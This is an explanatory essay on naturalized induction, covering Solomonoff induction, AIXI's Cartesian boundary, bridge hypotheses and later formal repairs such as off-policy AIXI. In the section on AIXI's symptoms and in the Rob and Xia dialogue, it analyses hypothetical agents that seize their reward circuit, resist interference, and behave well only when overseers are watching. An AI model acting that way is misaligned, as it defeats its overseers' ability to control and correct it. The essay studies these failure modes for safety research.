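# Naturalized Induction: How a Reasoner Can Model a World That Contains It

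## Predicting a world from outside it, and the need for bridge hypotheses

Naturalized induction is the open problem of how a reasoner should learn from data when the reasoner, its senses and its computations are physical parts of the world it is learning about. The standard mathematical ideal of learning, Solomonoff induction, instead describes a predictor that receives data from a world but is not part of it.

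Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the problem its present form on Facebook, where he posted some thoughts about it and answered questions for several hours. Rob Bensinger then turned this material into a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014, starting with *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020), an index to the series, describes the goal as a prediction algorithm that includes itself, its data and its hypotheses among the things its physics must explain.

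### Solomonoff induction

Suppose 0s and 1s arrive one at a time and the task is to predict the next one. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, takes every computer program that prints bits as a hypothesis about the source. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. When a bit arrives, the predictor deletes every program that did not print it. The chance that the next bit is a 1 is then the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs about to print a 1, leaving aside programs that never print another bit. In symbols, the weight left after a string x is

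M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

and the chance of a 1 next is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

The real method uses infinitely many programs. Four are enough to show the arithmetic, with lengths invented for the purpose:

| Program | Length in bits | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 | 1/8 |
| Repeat 01 | 5 | 1/32 |
| Repeat 0110 | 7 | 1/128 |
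| Print 0101, then 1 forever | 9 | 1/512 |

Let the data be 0101. All four programs print a 0 first, so the first bit eliminates none of them, and the predictor assigns a probability of 64/85, about 75%, to another 0. The second bit is a 1, which eliminates the first program. The third bit, a 0, eliminates the program that repeats 0110, and the fourth eliminates nothing. The two remaining programs have weights in the ratio 16 to 1, and the predictor assigns a probability of about 94% to a 0 coming next.

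The method is well regarded because of a guarantee about how fast this works. If a program of ℓ bits generates the stream, it is never deleted, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−ℓ). Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half. So if the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor can make that kind of mistake at most 1,000 times, however long the stream runs. A similar bound holds when the source is random, as long as a program can compute its probabilities.

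No computer can run the method in full, because no computable predictor can meet the guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that simulates it and always prints the bit it considers less likely. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses this problem alongside another familiar one, that a program's length depends on the machine chosen to run it. The usual answer to the second problem, which the paper notes, is that predictors that start from different machines converge as data accumulate. Bensinger's objection is separate from both problems and would stand even if computing power were unlimited and everyone agreed on the machine.

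### AIXI and the boundary

Solomonoff induction only watches. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed as an ideal agent, also acts. It runs in cycles. In cycle k it sends out an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ (a camera image, say, coded as a number) and a reward rₖ. Each hypothesis is now a program q that takes in AIXI's actions and prints observations and rewards, and AIXI deletes the programs that would have printed a different history. It then picks its action by this rule:

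aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q that print o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when given a₁…aₘ

The bracket after each "max" or Σ shows what it ranges over, and m is the last cycle for which AIXI plans. The formula is easiest to read from the right. W is the Solomonoff weight of one complete history, past and future. AIXI multiplies W by the reward still to come in that history, sums over everything the environment might send back, and assumes it will choose the best action at each later cycle. It then takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected reward, giving more weight to simpler environments.

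Bensinger pictures the arrangement as two machines, Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent, and Everett is everything else that matters to Alice's success. Each machine has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for its calculations. Whatever one machine prints appears on the other's input tape.

A small example shows that Alice can learn in this setting. Suppose Alice's work tape holds four hypotheses, each with 25% probability: Everett always replies 0, always replies 1, copies Alice's last bit, or flips it. Alice prints 1 and Everett replies 1. That leaves "always 1" and "copies", at 50% each. If Alice's goal is to receive 1s, it will print 1 forever, because both remaining hypotheses predict a 1 in reply and finding out which is true wouldn't get it any more 1s.

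Everett can affect Alice only through the bits copied onto Alice's input tape, which makes the copying a boundary between them. Everett cannot write on Alice's work tape, change Alice's program or switch Alice off. A physical computer has no such protection, since heat, a power cut or a technician can alter its memory without passing through its sensors. Giving Alice more hypotheses about Everett doesn't help, because each is only about what will appear on Alice's input tape.

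*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with Alexei, a person playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, while nothing in the game can directly alter his brain. Bensinger calls reasoners built this way Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body act on each other but could each exist without the other.

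### Cai and its two hypotheses

A reasoner inside its world needs hypotheses of another shape, and *Building Phenomenological Bridges* works out a toy example. An imaginary agent, Cai, has seen four groups of coloured patches (C for cyan, Y for yellow, M for magenta):

CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY

It has to predict the fifth. Cai starts out believing that it is the black centre tile of a closed 3×3 grid. ("Belief" is shorthand for how Cai's program weights its predictions.) Tiles are white, black or gray, and they change by fixed laws that act only between tiles sharing an edge. Cai assumes the four patches in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

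That gives Cai a theory about tiles and a record of colours, but Cai can't use the theory to predict the record without a bridge hypothesis. This is an uncertain, revisable belief about which physical states go with which experiences. Cai would need one even if the theory described the tiles as cyan, yellow and magenta, because a colour that Cai experiences is a different kind of thing from a colour that Cai supposes an unseen tile to have.

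Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and gray tiles magenta. Its physics is complicated. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, but stays black if it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the first of those laws, under which neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes. Dropping the other laws requires an odd bridge rule, under which gray tiles to the north look cyan, as if they were black.

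Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. The table shows the results of applying the laws forward from the same starting grid. It lists the five tiles that can change, in order from west through north to east (w for white, g for gray, b for black). The bottom row and Cai itself stay black throughout.

| Step | Colours seen | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | w w w w g | w w w w g |
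| 2 | CYYY | w w w g w | w w w g w |
| 3 | CYCM | w w b w g | w w g w g |
| 4 | CYYY | w w w g w | w g w g w |
| 5 | not yet seen | w w b w g | g w g w g |

A and B first differ at step 3, in how they explain the cyan patch to the north. Under A the tile there has turned black, while under B it is gray and Cai misperceives it. Cai's experience at that step is the same either way, but the grids now differ, so at step 5 A predicts CYCM and B predicts CMCM.

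Until that fifth group arrives, only the prior can favour one hypothesis over the other, and it has to weigh two different sorts of complexity, that of the physics and that of the bridge. For illustration, suppose A has 40 bits of physics and a 10-bit bridge, while B has 20 bits of physics and a 25-bit bridge. B is then 5 bits simpler overall and starts out 32 times as probable as A. If we instead assign B's bridge 35 bits, on the view that lopsided eyesight is stranger than untidy physics, A becomes 32 times as probable as B. Cai's data can't settle which figure is right.

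Penalizing the complexity of a bridge hypothesis too little or too much leads to absurd conclusions. If the penalty is close to zero, Cai can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each of its atoms to some elaborate experience. Such a bridge can account for any data, so the physical hypothesis explains nothing. If the bridge is allowed no complexity, the only rule left is that whatever Cai experiences exists exactly as experienced, and Cai must conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own mental states.

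If a designer builds in one bridge rule and prevents Cai from doubting it, Cai doesn't have to weigh competing bridge hypotheses, but it also can't correct the rule. The rule may be wrong from the start, because no designer knows for certain how a machine's perceptions arise from its physics. It also goes out of date as soon as somebody changes the hardware.

### Three ways to build the distinction

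Cai's trouble comes from treating experiences and physical things as separate types. Bensinger uses TALE-SPIN, a 1976 program that wrote short stories, to show what can go wrong when a program doesn't separate them. In one story, Henry Ant slips and falls into a river near his friend Bill Bird, and the next sentence is "Gravity drowned." TALE-SPIN represented falling as one character moving another, so it put gravity in the river with Henry. Henry's friend could rescue him, but gravity had no friends and no recorded ability to swim. A reasoner with this flaw would treat its own sensations as more physical objects, and might try to find the weight of a memory address.

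The Cartesian version of Cai makes the opposite mistake. If we rewrite the grid as Everett's work tape and the colours as bits on Alice's input tape (01 for cyan, 10 for magenta, 11 for yellow), Cai will predict as well as before. It has a kind of bridge, since it knows which tiles produce which colours. But it has no hypothesis in which the colours depend on tiles that make up Cai. It might expect to go on seeing colours after every tile in its brain had changed state. It could not consider that some change to its hardware would make it smell its surroundings instead of seeing them.

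Naturalized Cai keeps the two types, and its bridge hypotheses cover its own body as well as the world outside. If Cai is a block of tiles with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, it can hypothesize that its perceptions go with the state of the left-hand tiles and its decisions with the state of the right-hand ones. If its goal is to turn as many tiles gray as possible, this hypothesis gives it a reason to look after its sensor without anyone programming in a fear of broken sensors. With a broken sensor, it would act on worse information and fewer tiles would end up gray.

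The agent's bridge hypotheses must also cover the case where there is no experience at all, so that it can treat "an anvil lands on the sensor and the colours stop" as an ordinary hypothesis. Yudkowsky calls the worry about agents that can't represent this the anvil problem. The data can also come from inside the agent. Bensinger mentions a sense of how much memory is in use, from which an agent could infer that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory.

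All of this is a sketch. Bensinger gives no algorithm for naturalized Cai and no prior over its bridge hypotheses, and he says that even formalizing how bridge hypotheses should work is an open problem.

### Whether a reasoner needs bridges at all

Some readers doubted that bridges were necessary. A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* called them "merely an optimisation strategy". If Cai writes each hypothesis as a Python program, it can write A as a grid plus a translation step, or as one tangled routine that gives the same colours in every possible circumstance. No evidence could distinguish the two versions. On this view, Cai believes in the behaviour of the whole program, and dividing it into physics and bridge is a convenience for minds that are good at picturing objects.

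This seems right about prediction. It even has an advantage, because the length of the whole program counts the complexity of physics and bridge together, so nobody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. It is weaker once Cai has to do more than predict colours. A Cai that is meant to turn tiles gray needs hypotheses with tiles in them, and the tangled routine may not contain anything that corresponds to a tile. A routine that only prints the next colour also needs a special way to handle the case where there is no next colour.

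Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, considers the question from the reasoner's side. He concedes that bridge hypotheses are awkward, and that a designer could easily get the penalties for physics and bridges out of proportion. But learning from experience requires one process that supplies data and another that the data revise. Cai would see colours but expect nothing if it had only the first, and its picture of the world would never change if it had only the second. If it had both but no bridge between them, it would collect data without using them. Even though the world is all one kind of stuff, it can still be easier to model with two kinds of representation.

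This shows that data and hypotheses need some link, but not that the link has to be a separate hypothesis with its own prior. The commenter's tangled routine also contains a link, though an implicit one. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* later presented a theory that needs no separate bridge rules, because it uses beliefs about physics and mathematics to infer which computations the universe is running.

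Bensinger allows for one possible exception, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai had raised. An updateless agent chooses once the best overall policy for turning inputs into actions, and doesn't revise its beliefs as data come in. In the discussion under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a commenter called cousin_it explained how such an agent could find itself in the world without a bridge hypothesis. The agent has a full description of its own code and a prior over programs for the whole world, one of which might be a cellular automaton containing a computer that runs the agent. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program turns inputs into outputs in this way, the world turns out like that". To prove one, it has to notice that certain events in the world depend on each other exactly as its own outputs depend on its inputs. In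 doing so, it finds the transistors that run it, including those of any other copies the world contains.

Others defended the idea with an analogy from arithmetic. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no physical computer searching for a counterexample will find one, and nobody thinks we need a special bridge between number theory and computers to draw that conclusion. A decision procedure's output is also a mathematical fact, so it should have physical consequences in the same way.

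A drawback of this approach, which cousin_it pointed out, is that the agent's goals must refer directly to the world program, at the lowest level of physics. A designer who wants the agent to make paperclips would have to define a paperclip at that level, but people know paperclips only by how they look and feel. The designer therefore needs a bridge hypothesis to specify the goal, even though the agent no longer needs one in its beliefs.

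Yudkowsky granted that UDT might capture one aspect of the bridging problem but declined to call it a solution. UDT doesn't specify which worlds belong in the prior or how much weight each should get. It assumes that the agent can recognize a process in the world as equivalent to itself, and nobody had a procedure for this. UDT as he wrote it also chooses among maps from sensory inputs to actions, so the inputs must already be specified.

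One defender answered the last point by saying that a preprocessor could convert every signal to a standard digital format before UDT saw it, and asked why a reasoner should ever need to work without a fixed boundary around its senses. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an agent that gives itself another sensor. An agent with bridge hypotheses could treat any event in its memory as an observation and learn what that event goes with, whereas the updateless agent needs someone to revise the map. Yudkowsky thought the updateless agent might instead treat the version with the new sensor as a successor it had decided to build. That would turn the difficulty into another unsolved problem, how an agent can justifiably trust a successor that reasons as it does.

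## Does the boundary make AIXI act badly?

Bensinger argues that AIXI's boundary would cause problems in any machine with the same design, however much computing power it had. He lists three symptoms.

One of them is immortalism. Suppose somebody runs AIXI on a computer with unlimited power, rewards it for scientific discoveries and lets it design its own experiments. It drops an anvil on its own hardware to see what happens. AIXI can compare the observations and rewards that might follow the crash, but according to Bensinger it has no hypothesis in which they stop.

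Another is preference solipsism, which means that all of an agent's goals concern its own state. AIXI's goal is reward, which reaches it through a physical circuit. Once AIXI has learned how the circuit works, it can get reward more reliably by tampering with the circuit than by doing the work its programmers meant to reward. It then has a reason to stop anyone who might interfere.

The last symptom is AIXI's failure to improve itself. AIXI might discover the computer that runs it and learn its physics in detail. But every hypothesis treats AIXI's future actions as inputs from outside, so a faster processor wouldn't help AIXI choose better under any of them. Nate Soares, who restated the whole problem formally in 2015, gave the example in a LessWrong discussion of a scaled-down AIXI that wouldn't pay a penny to keep a cosmic ray from altering its induction code, because it assumes it will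 go on acting like AIXI whatever happens to the code.

### Seizing the reward

Bensinger grants that tampering with the reward circuit is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard. AIXI is defined to maximize the rewards on its input tape, and tampering does that. The problem is the mismatch between that goal and what the programmers wanted.

Alex Mennen, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, changes the goal and leaves the induction alone. In AIXI's formula, the reward in a given history is the same for all the programs whose weights make up W, so it can move inside that sum. Mennen then replaces it with a utility function U, which rates what happens in the program q when the agent takes a given series of actions:

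aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) Σ U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

The innermost sum runs over the same programs q as W does. Suppose U counts gray tiles. If the agent holds a picture of gray tiles in front of its camera, its observations change but the number of gray tiles in q does not, so the agent gains no utility.

Mennen's agent has the same prior and boundary as AIXI, but it has no incentive to seize its input channel. An embedded agent with a goal defined over its own inputs would still have that incentive. Bensinger notes that agents can have either fault without the other. Preference solipsism therefore comes mainly from how AIXI's designer defined the goal, and it is poor evidence against Solomonoff induction.

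A drawback of the change is that U has to identify the gray tiles in every program that fits the data, even a tangled one with no recognizable tiles. Mennen's agent also still acts on q from outside, so the change does not address the problems with anvils or upgrades.

### What a death costs in bits

Bensinger originally said that AIXI has no hypothesis under which its data end, which is wrong as stated. He showed his posts to three AIXI specialists and published their comments anonymously. One specialist pointed out that AIXI's programs necessarily include some that halt and some that run forever but stop printing output. Either kind of program can represent AIXI's death.

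Bensinger's second argument allows for such programs. For any program that prints everything AIXI has seen so far and then stops, another program prints the same data and carries on, and it is shorter because it needs no instruction to stop. A program that switches to an endless blank likewise has a shorter counterpart that needs no instruction to switch. Both programs in each pair fit the past equally well, so nothing AIXI has seen can change the ratio of their probabilities.

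If stopping takes 20 extra bits, the odds against it are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. Suppose AIXI expects a million more units of reward if it survives. At those odds, its expected loss from dropping the anvil is slightly less than one unit, so it would drop the anvil if it expected the experiment to bring in one extra unit.

The argument depends on how many bits it takes to make a program stop. The specialist who mentioned halting programs put AIXI's initial probability of dying at cycle t at about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. A typical number near a million takes about 20 bits to write down, so 20 bits is a reasonable figure for a death at an arbitrary moment. But a death by anvil doesn't happen at an arbitrary moment. A program might simulate the laboratory and print the signal on the camera's wire. When the anvil destroys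 the wire, the program might print zeros, print whatever is now in the same place, or search forever for the missing wire. Bensinger assumes, without proving it, that continuing to print always takes the fewest bits, and the answer could change with the programming language.

The choice of language matters more for AIXI than for prediction alone. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that no known theorem limits its effect on AIXI's behaviour, and describe unlucky choices that make AIXI misbehave drastically. An argument that depends on 20 bits is therefore vulnerable to the choice of language. The specialist thought that the right experience could bring AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying arbitrarily close to 1, and added that someone should prove or disprove this.

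Another specialist thought the worry was misplaced because, for an agent choosing actions, it makes no difference whether its observations end or it sees black forever with a fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable pattern, including endless black with a fixed reward. AIXI might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is a bad idea, but so might any learner that lacked the evidence, including a human. Adults keep children away from danger until the children know better, and AIXI's programmers could use rewards to do the same for AIXI.

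Hutter has made a similar point in conversation with Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo who works with him on AIXI. Hutter observed that people believed for most of history that they had immaterial souls, yet they mostly avoided destroying their bodies. A reader of Wyeth's account objected that people also feel pain, and that those born unable to feel it often injure themselves severely. Wyeth replied that engineers can give a robot sensors that lower its reward when something threatens to damage it.

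### Rob and Xia

Bensinger replies to defences of this kind in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for him and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia wants to train AIXI by taking away a little reward whenever it lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Rob sees three problems:

- AIXI would learn what its programmers consider dangerous, and it could predict that they would overlook an exotic threat.
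- Small punishments wouldn't teach it to fear an endless run of zeros. If it suspected that there was a heap of reward at the bottom of the cliff, it might jump to find out.
- It would notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and would expect none when nobody was there.

Xia then argues that an endless blank can be the simplest prediction. A Solomonoff predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should give a high probability to 2 followed by zeros forever. Rob accepts the example but doubts that AIXI's observations would look like that. By the time AIXI reached the cliff, it would have a long, messy record in which every run of zeros had ended and every punishment had stopped. He compares this to a morning when your toaster keeps burning and cutting you in implausible ways. You might well leave the toaster alone, but you wouldn't conclude that the universe will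 cease to exist if you try again.

Rob's best reply to the claim that any learner may lack the evidence is that people who have never died still expect to, because they have seen others of their kind die. AIXI can predict exactly what an anvil would do to a human or another robot, but Rob says it cannot apply this to itself because it doesn't regard itself as one mind among many.

This overstates the problem with AIXI's senses. One commenter imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share data. Each time somebody destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. A program in AIXI's hypothesis class could extend this pattern to the last machine. Another commenter pointed out that some programs simulate a robot with a camera, and that AIXI could learn from a mirror that its observations match what such a robot would see.

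The same commenter eventually found where the boundary still made a difference. In such a program, the simulated physics determines what the robot's camera picks up, but AIXI's action tape supplies the signal to its motors. If an anvil crushed the camera, the program could predict that the observations would end. If it crushed only the processor, the program would keep reading actions from the tape and moving the robot's arms, so it is harder for AIXI to learn that losing the processor would end its thinking than that losing the camera would end its observations.

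### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, made the idea of AIXI's death precise. Their starting point is that AIXI's predictions form a semimeasure, a probability-like assignment whose total may fall short of one. Suppose programs with half of the surviving weight predict a dark picture next, programs with three tenths of it predict a light one, and the rest will never print again. The predictions then add up to 0.8. Martin and his co-authors interpret the missing 0.2 as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it dies at this step. In general, for an environment ν, the chance of death at step t is

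L = 1 − Σ ν(eₜ | history, aₜ), summed over every possible percept eₜ,

where a percept is an observation together with a reward.

They prove that an agent maximizing expected reward treats this kind of death exactly like entering a state that gives zero reward forever. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example. At each step an agent can ask for 1 or 2 units of reward, but asking for 2 carries a one-half chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. Reward at the first step counts at half its value, at the second step a quarter, and so on. Always asking for 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always asking for 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3. An agent that knows the environment therefore prefers always asking for 1, although nobody has programmed it to avoid death.

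This caution depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either live for ten more steps at a reward of 0.5 each or die at once. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Living is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift doesn't change the agent's choices, because it affects every option equally. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero, and seeks it if rewards are always negative. They suggest that designers might use this to make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but warn that a suicidal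 agent would itself be a safety risk.

AIXI has to learn its environment, and here the results favour Bensinger. Suppose each step carries a 10% risk of death. AIXI's hypotheses also include a safe version of this environment, which gives AIXI the same experiences while it survives but never kills it. Each time AIXI survives a step, the risky hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the safe one. If the two start with equal weight, the odds after 50 steps are about 194 to 1 in favour of the safe one. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and AIXI can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk is.

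However, AIXI gets no evidence about actions it never takes. If it always chooses a safe action over jumping off a cliff, it can keep giving a high probability to the hypothesis that jumping would kill it. An AIXI that starts with a healthy fear of anvils can therefore keep it. But if it starts by giving death a one-in-a-million chance, surviving will never raise that estimate.

It is also unclear whether the missing probability has much to do with death. It comes from programs that stop producing output, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that they tend to stop when the agent would die. They consider it equally natural to read the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and they calculate expected utility with a method that in effect assumes the worst possible continuation. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the two readings agree, because the worst case is an endless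 run of zeros, which is worth the same as death. If rewards range from −1 to 0, death is still worth 0 but the worst case is an endless run of −1s, so an agent that read the missing probability as ignorance would have no reason to seek it out.

### An AIXI that recomputes its choices

Wyeth's own proposal deals with the processor. It starts from a gap in AIXI's definition, which specifies what AIXI does only after histories it could have produced itself. If an electrode in its hardware forces an action that AIXI wouldn't have chosen, the definition doesn't cover the resulting history and needs to be extended.

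The obvious extension is to take the recorded actions as they are and choose the best next one. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game and then being handed the controller. You would learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves, and AIXI would likewise learn nothing about its own hardware from the actions the electrode forced on it.

Wyeth's off-policy AIXI ignores the record of its actions and works out what it would have done. It computes the action it would have chosen at the start, adds the first percept it actually received, computes its next choice from those two, and continues up to the present. It then treats this reconstructed history as its own. The percepts normally include some view of what its body did, so it can compare the two. In this invented example, an engineer holds a magnet to one of its circuits during cycles 3 and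 4:

| Cycle | Choice it recomputes | Arm the camera sees move | Magnet in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | no |
| 2 | right | right | no |
| 3 | left | right | yes |
| 4 | left | right | yes |
| 5 | right | right | no |

With the obvious extension, AIXI would record that in cycle 3 it chose "right" and the right arm moved, which needs no explanation. Off-policy AIXI has "left" in its reconstructed history but a picture of the right arm moving, so programs in which a magnet near that circuit changes the action gain weight.

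Wyeth proves that this is the correct way to handle tampering. Let μ be the environment, and let f be a rule that gives the probability that each chosen action turns into some other one. Let μ_f be the environment you get by counting the tampering as part of the world, so that an agent's choices pass through f before they affect μ. Write π for ordinary AIXI's policy, π_off for the off-policy version, and f∘π_off for the off-policy version with its actions corrupted by f. For any series of percepts e,

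Σ μ^(f∘π_off)(a′, e) = μ_f^π(a*(e), e), summed over all series of corrupted actions a′.

Each side is the probability that the agent named in the exponent, acting in the environment to its left, produces the history in the brackets. The series a*(e) consists of the choices AIXI recomputes from e. Off-policy AIXI under tampering is exactly as likely to see any given series of percepts as ordinary AIXI would be if the tampering were part of the environment, so the two have the same expected reward. The two sides are equal because both agents make the same choice after the same percepts, and f then acts on that choice in the same way.

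One of the anonymous specialists had made the same point informally in reply to Bensinger. If one action has the effect of another from cycle 718 onwards, that is a different computable environment, and AIXI can learn it like any other.

Wyeth then argues that off-policy AIXI would leave the anvil alone. In this scenario, engineers show AIXI the world and tamper with its hardware in harmless ways before giving it powerful motors. AIXI learns how physical changes to a certain box corrupt its actions. The simplest extension of what it has learned is that crushing the box would corrupt them permanently, perhaps leaving it with zero reward forever. The theorem doesn't cover this last step, which relies informally on AIXI's skill at generalizing. Xia similarly suggests sticking a magnet on a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down.

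The harmless tampering has to come first, because Wyeth's agent learns about its hardware from mismatches between its choices and its body's movements. Seeing other computers might not be enough. The corruption must also follow a computable rule, or μ_f won't be among AIXI's hypotheses. Even then, the agent never comes to believe that its choices depend on its brain. When nobody is interfering, the choices it recomputes predict its movements perfectly, while a physical model of its brain predicts them only roughly. It therefore keeps treating its choices as free causes that a damaged machine may fail to carry out. Wyeth summarizes this by saying that the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will". This is enough to make it protect the machine, which was the practical point of the anvil problem, but it doesn't give the agent the self-knowledge Bensinger asked for.

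Self-improvement is a harder case. AIXI needs no upgrades, since by definition it performs computations that no computer can, but approximations of AIXI would choose better with more computing power. Wyeth suggests how an approximation might come to seek that power. After an upgrade, it would recompute its past choices, find that some of its actual actions were worse than the recomputed ones, and attribute the difference to corruption. It could then conclude that more computing power means less corruption. Wyeth has not been able to prove that this would happen, because an approximation's answers may be unstable as they converge on AIXI's.

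## What a formal solution must supply, and attempts to put the agent in its own hypotheses

Wyeth's repair gives AIXI a reason to protect its hardware but leaves the agent outside its own hypotheses. A full solution must specify what an embedded reasoner's hypotheses are and what it means to learn well with them. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) approaches this by asking what Solomonoff had to specify before his problem could have a solution.

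There were three choices to make: which environments the predictor might face, how to score its predictions in each one, and how much weight each environment gets. Solomonoff's environments are all the Turing machines (idealized computers, each running one program) that print bits. If Aₜ is the probability that predictor A gives to a 1 on turn t, and Mₜ is the bit that machine M then prints, A's score on M is

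S_M(A) = Σ [Mₜ log Aₜ + (1 − Mₜ) log(1 − Aₜ)], summed over the turns on which M prints a bit.

Only one of the two terms counts on each turn. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that gives a 1 a probability of 3/4 scores −0.42 if a 1 arrives and −2 if a 0 does. The overall score gives more weight to machines with short descriptions, where ⟨M⟩ is the length of M's description in bits:

SI(A) = Σ 2^(−⟨M⟩) · S_M(A), summed over all the machines M.

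Solomonoff induction is the ideal method for scoring well on SI. Soares wants a similar score for embedded agents, but finds that each of the choices becomes an open question.

A formal solution must first specify the class of environments the agent could be in. An embedded predictor A can only exist in an environment that runs it, and almost no Turing machines do. The natural class is therefore the machines that embed A, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "embed". If any translation from a machine's states to A's states counts, we can find A in almost anything by making the translation elaborate enough, just as an elaborate enough bridge let Cai believe in a universe made of one apricot. The class must also contain the real world. Current physics seems computable to any desired precision, but physics once seemed Newtonian, and Soares argues that an agent meant to surpass its designers'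 science shouldn't depend on their physics being right.

Defining the score is no easier. An embedded agent could cover its camera, predict black forever and always be right. Soares asks whether an agent should get credit for making its surroundings easier to predict, or for building a new sensor, and has no answer to either question. The world can also alter the agent's memory, so a different predictor may finish the test.

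Soares says only that the weighting must favour simple worlds and that simplicity may be hard to define over "possible realities". One reason is that the weighting has to cover the bridge as well as the physics, as Cai's two hypotheses show.

### The Heating Up game

Scoring gets harder when the agent acts. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by the total reward R_M(A) that it collects in each environment, again weighted by simplicity:

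LH(A) = Σ 2^(−⟨M⟩) · R_M(A)

This measure can't represent Soares's Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X opens the box and takes all ten, but requires the agent to reverse a hash, a scrambling of data that is easy to compute and very hard to undo. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

Suppose two agents both choose X. One has the answer stored in memory and stays cool, while the other finds it by brute search and overheats. The first should get a reward of 10 and the second 0. But an environment in Legg and Hutter's sense receives only the agent's actions, which are the same in both cases, so it gives both agents the same reward.

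In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers the game a poor test of AIXI. If a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn from experience which ones lead to heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair to it. Wyeth seems right about what such an agent could learn, but the measure still fails to distinguish the two agents.

Wyeth prefers a version in which overheating makes the agent take actions it didn't choose. Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler case to him, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory. Ordinary AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly.

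### A world too big to run

An embedded agent is also smaller than its world, and Soares shows that this rules out the obvious way to scale down Solomonoff induction. Suppose an inductor considers every program of up to 10 bits and runs each for up to 1,000 steps per turn. There are 2,046 such programs, so the inductor may need about two million steps per turn. A program that computes the inductor's world step by step must compute those steps too, which puts it far over the 1,000-step limit, so the inductor gives its own world a probability of zero.

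Raising the limit to a million steps increases the number of steps the inductor itself needs to about two billion. Removing the limits doesn't help either. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, so no program describes a world that contains a machine doing it.

The true program might still be only 8 bits long. The agent could easily store it but couldn't run it to find out what it predicts. Soares concludes that an embedded agent needs a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Ordinary Bayesian learning can't handle this, because it updates each hypothesis using the probability that hypothesis assigns to the data, which the agent here doesn't know.

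In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant put naturalized induction in a group of problems that they call embedded world-models. They list six others:

- realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses
- logical uncertainty
- high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of particles
- multi-level models, which connect descriptions of the same world at different levels
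- ontological crises, in which an agent finds that something it values is missing from its better model of the world
- anthropic reasoning, about how many copies of the agent exist

Soares treats several of these problems as parts of naturalized induction. Demski and Garrabrant use the name only for the narrower task of including the agent's model of itself in its model of the world. The division is useful because a theory can solve one of these problems without solving another. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that a bridge between self-knowledge and a theory of the universe is the right structure, since it is hard to imagine babies learning that way.

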